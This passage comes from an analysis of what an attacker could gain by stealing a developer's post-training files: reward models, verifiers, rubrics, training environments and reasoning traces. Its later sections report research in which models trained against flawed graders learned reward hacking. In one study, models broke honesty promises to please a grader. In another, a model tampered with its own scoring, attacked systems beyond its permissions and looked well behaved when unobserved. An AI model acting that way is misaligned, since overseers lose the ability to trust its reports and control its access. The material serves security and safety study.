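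As RL changes the policy, its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining among the usual remedies for overoptimisation, along with estimating the reward model's uncertainty and merging several models. Malik and colleagues note that a developer can start each new reward model from the improved policy. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA trained a new variant of an earlier reward model for one of Nemotron 3.5 Super's teachers, adding newly collected preference data to the training mix. An attacker would need new preference judgements to update a stolen copy in this way.

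Malik and colleagues have most clearly measured how much the match matters. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The team then checked whether reward models that score high on the benchmark are useful.

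A reward model's benchmark score largely predicts how well it works for best-of-n sampling. The SFT-only version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, and 113 reward models each selected the response they scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its selections was 0.87.

The results with RL were very different. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

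| Reward models used | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tülu models, with Tülu's preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tülu models, with only Skywork's older preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built from Tülu models to perform badly, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

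The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16, but were nearly useless for RL. Tülu's developers reached 60.3 from the same starting point using DPO. If that counts as the developer's finished model, the recovered share was 6 to 37 per cent for the Llama-based reward models and 87 to 106 per cent for the nine in the first row. The gap remained when the team reran the RL with the Llama-based reward models under a weaker KL penalty.

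The mismatch could be worse for an attacker. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their post-training. The team also left out any reward model with a different tokenizer from Tülu's, because using one is complicated. An attacker's model would often have a different base and a different tokenizer.

Other studies confirm that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between accuracy and training results among the top models on the first RewardBench. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but those that answered directly trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge saved partway through training, at 79.2 per cent accuracy, also trained a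 better policy than a later version did at 82.3 per cent. The direct judges' advantage may partly reflect the gold judge, which also answered directly. A different judge preferred stories from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

It is not settled why the mismatch hurts RL so much, but one cause may be that reward models are biased towards responses from their own base model and its close relatives. Malik and colleagues had many reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked such responses higher than the other families did. A stolen reward model might push the attacker's model towards the developer's style as well as towards better answers.

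Another possible cause is a small spread in the reward model's scores. In the type of RL that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses, a response's probability changes according to how far its reward is from the policy's average reward. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a weak model writes, the weak model can learn very slowly even when the responses are ranked correctly. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a small spread would not hurt it.

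There is also evidence that reward models can work across model families. Training a Qwen model with Skywork's reward model, which was built from a Llama model, made it better at chat than the finished version from Qwen's maker. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on four finished models with five existing reward models. The average change across 20 benchmarks ranged from −0.2 to +4.0 points. The smaller of two reward models from InternLM's maker improved the InternLM policy by 1.3 points but did not help either Qwen policy. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model helped a Qwen policy slightly more than a Llama one.

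The averages don't show losses in particular skills. With the smaller InternLM reward model, the Llama policy's score rose from 15.6 to 25.4 on general tasks but fell from 70.7 to 59.2 on coding. An attacker who used a stolen reward model only for chat would need to check that other skills had not got worse.

Dou and colleagues' own design, POLAR, transferred much better. They first trained it to recognise whether two responses came from the same model, then adjusted it using human rankings. It scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter version raised the four policies by 6.0 to 9.0 points, and Llama gained the most, although POLAR came from an InternLM model. However, POLAR needs a good reference answer for every training prompt, so a thief would want the file of reference answers too. Imitating the same answers through SFT changed the averages of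 three of these policies by −0.3 to +1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from the reward model.

NVIDIA also trains policies with reward models from a different model family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a reward model that the company built from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to train its own Nano model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another NVIDIA policy trained with a reward model made in the same way. The family mismatch may matter less for a large judge that reasons in words than for an 8-billion-parameter model that returns a number, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

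Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself. The same reasoning applies to an attacker, who could use a stolen preference dataset to train a reward model starting from their own policy, which would restore the match between the two. For RL on an unrelated model, the dataset is therefore probably more useful than a small reward model trained on it. A stolen reward model is also useful only if it beats the free ones, such as an open 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork that led RewardBench 2 in 2025 with 84.1 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5.

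### Reward models that contain the developer's own model

A stolen reward model can give an attacker a large part of a language model as well as a source of scores. In the standard design, a developer takes a trained language model and replaces its output layer, which gives a probability to each possible next token, with a small layer that returns one number. *Llama 2* describes this design, with the rest of the architecture identical to the language model's. For images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model that Meta assembled from its own fine-tuned vision model and its text reward model.

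The output layer is a tiny part of a large model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an internal width of 7,168 numbers per token. An output layer with one row per token would have about 0.9 billion parameters, or 0.06 per cent of the total. If a developer turned a model of this size into a reward model in the standard way, the file would keep more than 99.9 per cent of the parameters, though training would change their values.

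Generative reward models keep even the output layer, because they need it to write their verdicts. DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company used DeepSeek-V3 itself to give feedback on open-ended questions, taking a vote over several verdicts. On the first RewardBench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, or 89.6 with six votes, while the best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3's size as 671 billion parameters.

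DeepSeek stopped using reward models that return only a single number for DeepSeek-V4. The policy being trained also serves as the reward model, so there may be no separate reward model to steal. RL improves the policy's judging along with its answers, and DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small set of human annotations.

NVIDIA's reward model for Nano is also a complete language model. It has 235 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the policy, Nano, which has 30 billion according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). At two bytes per parameter, the reward model would take up about 470 gigabytes and Nano about 60. But NVIDIA built the reward model from a model that Alibaba had already published, so a thief would gain only what NVIDIA's extra training added.

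| Policy | Origin of its reward model | Size of the reward model | What a stolen copy would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Meta's own chat checkpoints | Same architecture as the language model, apart from the output layer | Most of a Meta chat model, after further training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The model itself | 671 billion parameters | A complete DeepSeek model |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 235 billion parameters | A public model with NVIDIA's extra training |
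| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy in training | 284 billion or 1.6 trillion parameters | A complete DeepSeek model, at some stage of training |

Most of these companies have released their main models openly, so the table is useful mainly as a guide to what closed developers might do. Closed developers seldom publish how they build their reward models. If one of them built its reward model from its strongest model, a thief who took the reward model would also have most of the weights of a strong model, and the assumption that the attacker has only a weaker base model would no longer hold. This is an inference from the published designs.

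Indirect evidence suggests that a language model's abilities survive its conversion into a reward model. Malik and colleagues built reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Those built from the base model averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, those from Tülu's SFT model 68.2, and those from Meta's finished model 72.8. A reward model built from a 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen family, which is known for mathematics, scored 71.6 on the mathematics questions, while one built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9. Reward models therefore keep some of what post-training taught their parent models. These results measure judging, however, and do not establish how well a converted model could still write.

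An attacker who stole a standard reward model would still lack a working output layer for text. The model would need further training before it could write again, and it might well fall short of the original. It might also predate the developer's last rounds of RL and so lack the skills they added. A generative reward model can already write, but if the developer trained it only to compare responses, its other skills may have weakened. DeepSeek-V4's combined design would leave fewer gaps because the same weights learn to answer and to judge. However, DeepSeek trains separate specialists and then distils them into the final model, so a copy from the RL stage would probably be strong in one field and weaker in others.

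An attacker who wanted the reward model for its scores would also need the material used with it, such as reference responses and rubrics. NVIDIA's alignment teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super learns from comparisons between each of its responses and a fixed response by Google's Gemma 4 31B, and its reward is the average of separate scores against a rubric. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, the reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. With 16 responses per prompt, the number Nano used in its RL, a 235-billion-parameter model would have to make 120 comparisons for every prompt. An attacker who had enough compute for this might get more from using the large model directly.

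A reward model made from a developer's best model needs the same protection as the final weights, however the developer's security rules classify it. Building the reward model from a smaller or public model, as NVIDIA did for Nano, would limit the loss from a theft. But a smaller reward model could make training worse, since Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally produced better policies.

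## Stolen verifiers, grading models and training environments

Where a program can check an answer, a developer doesn't need a reward model. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces to the post-training recipe for Tülu 3. People often use "environments" to mean everything that such training needs. An attacker could find four different things under that name: the checking code, the tasks with their reference answers and hidden tests, the rubrics with the grader model that applies them, and the simulated workplaces where agents practise.

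### Checking code and tasks

Code that checks answers is worth the least to an attacker, because most of it is public or easy to rewrite. Public checkers do make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and report that rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14 per cent of right ones on average. A lab's private checker may well recognise more ways of writing an answer, but that seems to be a small advantage. In one of the studies, correcting a checker's rejections of right answers raised the trained model's score only from 51.8 to 54.5.

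Good tasks take more work to replace, because each one needs a correct answer or a sound set of tests. Even so, developers can build many coding tasks automatically, and an attacker could do the same without stealing anything. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a public pipeline that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails without it, every failing test passes with it, and no other test breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained. For comparison, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

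Private tasks are more valuable if they come from unpublished code or documents, or if people have carefully checked the tests. Automatic tests let many mistakes through. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from the training data of an open coding model. Of these, 19.4 per cent passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the bug report described. Language models also did badly at repairing the tests, since 61.9 per cent of the new tests they wrote failed on the correct solution. A lab that has paid engineers to close such gaps therefore has tests that an attacker can't cheaply regenerate.

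### How a group of attempts becomes a lesson

Most open reasoning models learn from these checks through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. For each task, the policy writes a group of G attempts and the verifier gives each attempt i a reward r_i, usually 1 or 0. GRPO then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

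The result, A_i, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage.

Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each incorrect attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. These figures use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the number of attempts, G. Some teams divide by G − 1 instead, which changes the advantages in the first example to +1.62 and −0.54.

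If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO without the division by σ, which has the same problem.

### Tasks set for a stronger model

A developer has good reason to choose tasks that its own model solves some of the time, and a weaker model may almost never solve them. If a model solves a task with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance that the group teaches it nothing is

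$$P_{\text{nothing}} = (1-p)^n + p^n$$

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use this formula to decide which tasks deserve reinforcement learning. With eight attempts, it gives the following.

| Chance of solving the task in one attempt | Groups of eight that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

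At a success rate of 20 per cent, about 83 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success. At 1 per cent, only 7.7 per cent do, and the attacker gains nothing from generating the other 92.3 per cent. Matching the 83 per cent would take about 178 attempts per task, 22 times as many. Generating attempts was already the slowest part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

The bottom rows matter too. A developer may well drop a task once its model solves it nearly every time, because training on it no longer improves the model much. An attacker with a weak model would probably gain more from a lab's retired tasks than from its newest ones.

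Surge AI, which sells training data and environments, has published results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the same office tasks. The 122-billion-parameter model earned some reward within four attempts on 16.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.4 per cent for the 35-billion-parameter model. Public tasks can also be too hard. Qu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used mathematics set, even with 32 attempts at each.

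A toy experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) had a model enter a passcode by pressing coloured buttons in the right order. With one passcode, the model's success rate rose from 60 to 100 per cent within eight updates. With another, it never succeeded, even in groups of 256 attempts. A single lucky success might have been enough to start it learning.

Training on easy tasks may not help an attacker's model learn hard ones. Qu and colleagues mixed easy mathematics problems with hard ones. The model made faster progress at first, but it ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than a model trained on the hard ones alone. They think this happens because training keeps improving the answers that already earn rewards.

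Two other remedies worked better, and both depend on what else is in the stolen files. One is partial credit. Surge AI's graders check each task against several criteria, and when the company rewarded the fraction of criteria met, the share of tasks on which the larger Qwen model earned any reward rose from 16.8 to 82.7 per cent. A model may still learn nothing from some of those tasks, because the attempts in a group must earn different amounts, but a grader with separate criteria gives a weak model more to learn from than one that only passes or fails each attempt.

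The other remedy is to give the model the start of a worked solution. Qu and colleagues did this for each hard problem and let the model write the rest. The model then became better at solving the same problems without help, and its single-attempt success rate on competition mathematics rose from 48 to as much as 58 per cent. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also describes partial solutions making many unsolvable problems learnable. A stolen set of tasks with full solutions is therefore more useful to a weak attacker than one with only final answers, although researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning adds abilities that the base model lacked.

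### Rubrics and the grader behind them

Simple programs can't recognise the right answer to many questions. A good diagnosis, for example, can take many forms. For these questions, developers write a rubric for each prompt, and a grader model checks which criteria a response meets. In an interview in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026), Yunzhong He, who works on post-training at the data company Scale AI, compares a rubric to a professor's marking scheme. The assistant who marks the papers doesn't need to be especially clever, because the professor has already written down what counts.

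Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the grader's verdicts into a reward as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The weight w_k is positive for something the response should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The verdict g_k is 1 if the grader decides criterion k applies to the response, and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault in the third scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

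The reward depends on the grader as well as the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same medical and science rubrics to several graders and compared each grader's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models.

| Grader | Agreement on medicine | Agreement on science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
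| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, graded almost as well as GPT-5. An attacker with stolen rubrics could therefore use a free grader, at least for questions of this difficulty. The rubrics are probably more worth stealing than the grading model because they contain the expert's knowledge.

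A grader can be less capable than the rubrics' author, but one that is too weak can waste good rubrics. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three frontier judges rejected 39 per cent of these credits early in training and 65 per cent at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

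Even the best grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked frontier judges to compare responses from before and after training with the stronger grader. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and most of the rubric's criteria rewarded including particular content. An attacker would inherit such gaps and might not notice them without people who could judge the answers independently.

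### What acquired environments have added

Nobody has published the results of training on stolen environments. The nearest evidence comes from companies that sell environments, since a buyer, like a thief, receives tasks that somebody else made.

*Training frontier knowledge work agents* (September 2026), a guide by Mercor, gives the fullest account. Mercor hires professionals to write training tasks, which take place in simulated companies it calls worlds. Each world has dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slideshows, as well as email and chat. An agent might have to find figures in several files and write a report from them.

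The company used 1,928 such tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open Alibaba model. It then tested the model on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in the same fields, none of which shared a world or a prompt with the training set. The share of tasks solved in one attempt, known as Pass@1, rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent, a relative gain of about 70 per cent, though the trained model still failed almost three quarters of the time. The training set was less than 2 per cent of the size of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning file.

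Mercor was reporting on its own product and also made the benchmark. The training tasks have the same form as the test tasks, so the model may have gained partly by getting used to that form. Some of the skill carried over, though. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor replaced the software that connects the model to its tools, and scores also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. In a similar experiment, Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B on office tasks with no coding and found that it also did better on software benchmarks.

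Earlier results from Mercor support the same conclusion. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported in January that training on fewer than 1,000 expert tasks had nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents. In February, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) described a model that took first place in corporate law after training on almost 2,000 cases.

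None of these reports compares the paid tasks with the same number of free ones, a comparison needed to measure the harm from a theft. Mercor argues that the data mattered most, because its best change to the training algorithm added 3.9 points in tests on a smaller model, while the full training added 10 to 12. But repairs to the tools and the surrounding software raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.74 to 28.69 per cent before any training. Mercor sells the training worlds and tasks but has published these repairs, its training code and the finished weights, so a thief who took the tasks would already have access to most of the rest.

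The attacker would still need to run the stolen environments. In Mercor's setup, every attempt opens a fresh copy of a simulated company, and a language model grades the result. With more than 800 attempts running at once, the graders hit their usage limits. Tasks graded by comparing files before and after the agent's work were also hard to learn from until Mercor replaced the program that made the comparison. If the stolen copy lacked a fix like this, the attacker could be left with tasks that looked complete but taught the model very little.

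Kourabi and Patel think that Surge AI sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and they believe that access to its environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They give no measurements that would separate the effect of the environments from that of everything else the two labs did. If they are right, the bought environments helped companies that already had strong base models and the staff to use them, so an attacker with neither could expect less benefit.

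Some training environments are so cheap that stealing them would save little money. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million. An environment full of realistic files, with expert tasks and marking schemes, is harder to replace, mainly because professionals have to spend time building it.

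### Reward hacking with a stolen grader

Reward hacking is overoptimisation against a verifier or grader, in which the model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Developers deal with it continually. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, used its verifier for training and found that the agent had learned to put complicated code into its messages, which led the grader model to accept wrong answers. An extra check on message style stopped this. Anyone who had copied the verifier's first version would have had to discover and fix the problem again.

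A later version could contain many such fixes, but they answer the tricks that the developer's own model found. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how much the choice of trick depends on the model in training. They audited seven grader models for 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, and trained a small Qwen model against each grader. For each kind of answer they calculated what they call its exposure:

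$$E = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

Exposure is N × p × f, the number of rewards the trick should earn in the first training step. N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses in which the model uses the trick at the start of training, and f is the share of problems on which the grader accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick the model uses 2 per cent of the time and the grader accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

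In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the grader, the first trick to become common was the one with the highest exposure, while the trick that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, and the model exploited a different one each time. An attacker who steals the grader also gets its acceptance rate for each trick (f), but how often the trick is tried (p) depends on the attacker's own model. A weakness that the developer never noticed, because its model almost never gave that kind of answer, could therefore be the first one that another model exploits. The effect may be slower in practice, because the team had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training to see it within 300 steps.

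Hard tasks make the problem worse. Exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on easier ones. Much of the difference comes from GRPO, which gives a very large advantage to a false success in a group of failures. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a similar result with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to pass every check on its writing to earn the normal reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" had spread to half the responses by step 38. With partial credit on seven checks, this took until step 77. Very easy tasks also sped up the hack in these experiments. An attacker whose model is too weak for the stolen tasks would therefore have few real successes to train on, and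 the training would strongly encourage the model to cheat.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without reference answers caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. A stolen grader might therefore work well at first and become less reliable as the attacker's model improved.

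Much of a developer's protection against models cheating on tasks is outside the grader, so stolen test files would not include it. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists several shortcuts that coding agents took during development, two of which reached rates of about 20 per cent before the team blocked them. Each shortcut needed its own fix in the system that runs the tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading submitted code on a separate machine image, while one model checks passing solutions for cheating and others investigate suspicious tasks.

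The attacker also couldn't rely on the training logs to find the cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no analysis of the prompts, responses and verifier verdicts alone can show which accepted answers are correct. A person or another system has to check a sample of the answers. A strong public model could do some of this checking, but rubric-based training also produces subtler tricks, such as self-praise and padding, which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as hard to detect.

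Long training against graders may make a model more responsive to what it believes they reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewarded, then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A flaw in a stolen grader could therefore do more damage the longer the attacker trained.

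In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. This is close to what a thief would do by training on stolen environments without fixing them first. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests it also tampered with its own scoring and attacked systems it had no permission to access. It seemed well behaved where there was no obvious grader, so a thief could easily miss the problem. The researchers consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for a training run without their usual work to prevent and detect reward hacking. The developer's list of known exploits would spare a thief some of that work, so it makes sense to store the list, and the software that blocks the exploits, separately from the tasks and graders.

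## Stolen reasoning traces and expert demonstrations

Of the post-training files, worked responses are the easiest for an attacker to use. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only the responses, a base model and ordinary training software. The attacker doesn't have to run a reward model, set up a simulated workplace or have the model generate its own responses during training.

Researchers call this distillation. The model that wrote the responses is the teacher, and the model that learns to imitate them is the student. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the student's loss is

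$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the student, and y_{<t} is all the response's tokens before token t. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 50 per cent, and 4.61 if the student gives it 1 per cent.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student on every token in the file, while reinforcement learning (RL) with a verifier usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. SFT also works on problems that the student never solves alone, from which it would learn nothing under GRPO. However, very small models can struggle to learn from long traces.

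### How developers make the file

*DeepSeek-R1* describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek made its traces. DeepSeek first trained its own large model with RL, then had it write several responses to each prompt. It checked some answers with fixed rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a reference answer. It kept only correct responses and threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples on writing, translation, factual questions and other everyday tasks.

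The finished file has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, it would be about 17 gigabytes, roughly a quarter the size of Olmo 3's 32B weights. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. The rest went to training the models, and a thief with the file would benefit from that training without having to repeat it.

Human demonstrations played a smaller part. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand examples in a natural, conversational style. The model trained on these examples scored 71.7 on following instructions, while R1-Zero, an earlier model that went straight to RL, scored 46.6. But it scored only 59.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek blames the small number of examples for the lower mathematics score. It also argues that human-written answers often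 leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

Expert demonstrations are probably more valuable where no program can check the answer. For such tasks, DeepSeek had human annotators create training examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. Stolen demonstrations of legal or medical work could give an attacker similar examples, but no public experiment measures how much they would help.

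For agents, the equivalent of a trace is a session, which *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a system message, a task, and then a series of actions, each followed by what the agent saw as a result. To create training sessions for *RepoEviAgent* (2026), researchers had an open model, GLM-5.3, attempt each question about a codebase four times, with up to 250 turns per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the attempts against a rubric, and the researchers kept only those that met every mandatory criterion. They prepared one version of the dataset for student models with a 256,000-token context window and another for those limited to 128,000 tokens, splitting and summarising sessions that were too long for the smaller window.

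### The same model trained both ways

DeepSeek ran the most informative experiment on how much such a file helps. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model with RL and another with SFT on the 800,000 examples. In the RL run, the model had to write over five million responses, 512 at each of more than 10,000 steps. The SFT run needed only two or three passes through the finished file.

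| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SFT on the file | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek's own base model after SFT on the file | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| The finished R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. SFT won on all four tests, by the widest margin on AIME.

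Later work suggests that any flaws in DeepSeek's RL explain little of the gap. *DAPO* (2025) describes an improved RL method that took the same base model from near 0 to 50 on AIME 2024 in half as many steps as DeepSeek used. A plain version of GRPO reached only 30. If the attacker's model starts at about 0, the stolen traces recover 91 per cent of the gap to R1, or 76 per cent when measured from the 50 that the attacker could have reached with DAPO.

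The third row of the table shows the result of SFT on the same file with a much stronger base model. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6 on AIME before any reasoning training, so SFT on the file closed 97 per cent of the gap to the finished R1. The last round of RL added less than two points on each of the four tests but improved chat more, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6. An attacker with the file and an equally good base model would therefore have matched most of R1's reasoning ability but not its chat quality.

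The attacker could also run RL after SFT. DeepSeek expected this to improve its distilled models substantially and left the work to others. Early results were mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several attempts to improve DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and found that only one, DeepScaleR, brought robust gains across benchmarks. Some of the others did better on AIME 2024 without a significant gain on AIME 2025. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences in scores mean little.

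### How few traces are enough

Early experiments produced large gains from small files of reasoning traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 56.7. They got similar results when they updated fewer than 5 per cent of the parameters, which makes the training even cheaper.

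Other teams used far less data. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) trained the same model on 817 examples and reached 57.1 on AIME 2024 and 94.8 on MATH-500. The examples were all mathematics, but the score on GPQA's science questions also rose, from 48.0 to 66.7. Another model, s1, trained from the same Qwen model on 1,000 examples, scored 56.7 on AIME 2024, according to its Hugging Face page. Its developers chose those examples from a set of 59,000, and training on the full set brought no substantial gain.

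A thousand traces of 6,000 tokens each would be only about 24 megabytes. A developer that watches for large transfers could easily miss a file that small, so the smallest and most carefully chosen sets may need the closest protection.

Much of the work of building these small sets went into choosing the problems, and a thief would get the results without repeating it. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept the ones that stronger reasoning models often failed. In a separate test using sets of 500 problems, replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised the AIME 2024 score by about 16 points.

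However, Qwen2.5 had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the instruct version had also been through Alibaba's post-training, so these small files did not teach the model mathematics from scratch. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0 on AIME 2024. They conclude that a few good examples can draw out knowledge a model already has.

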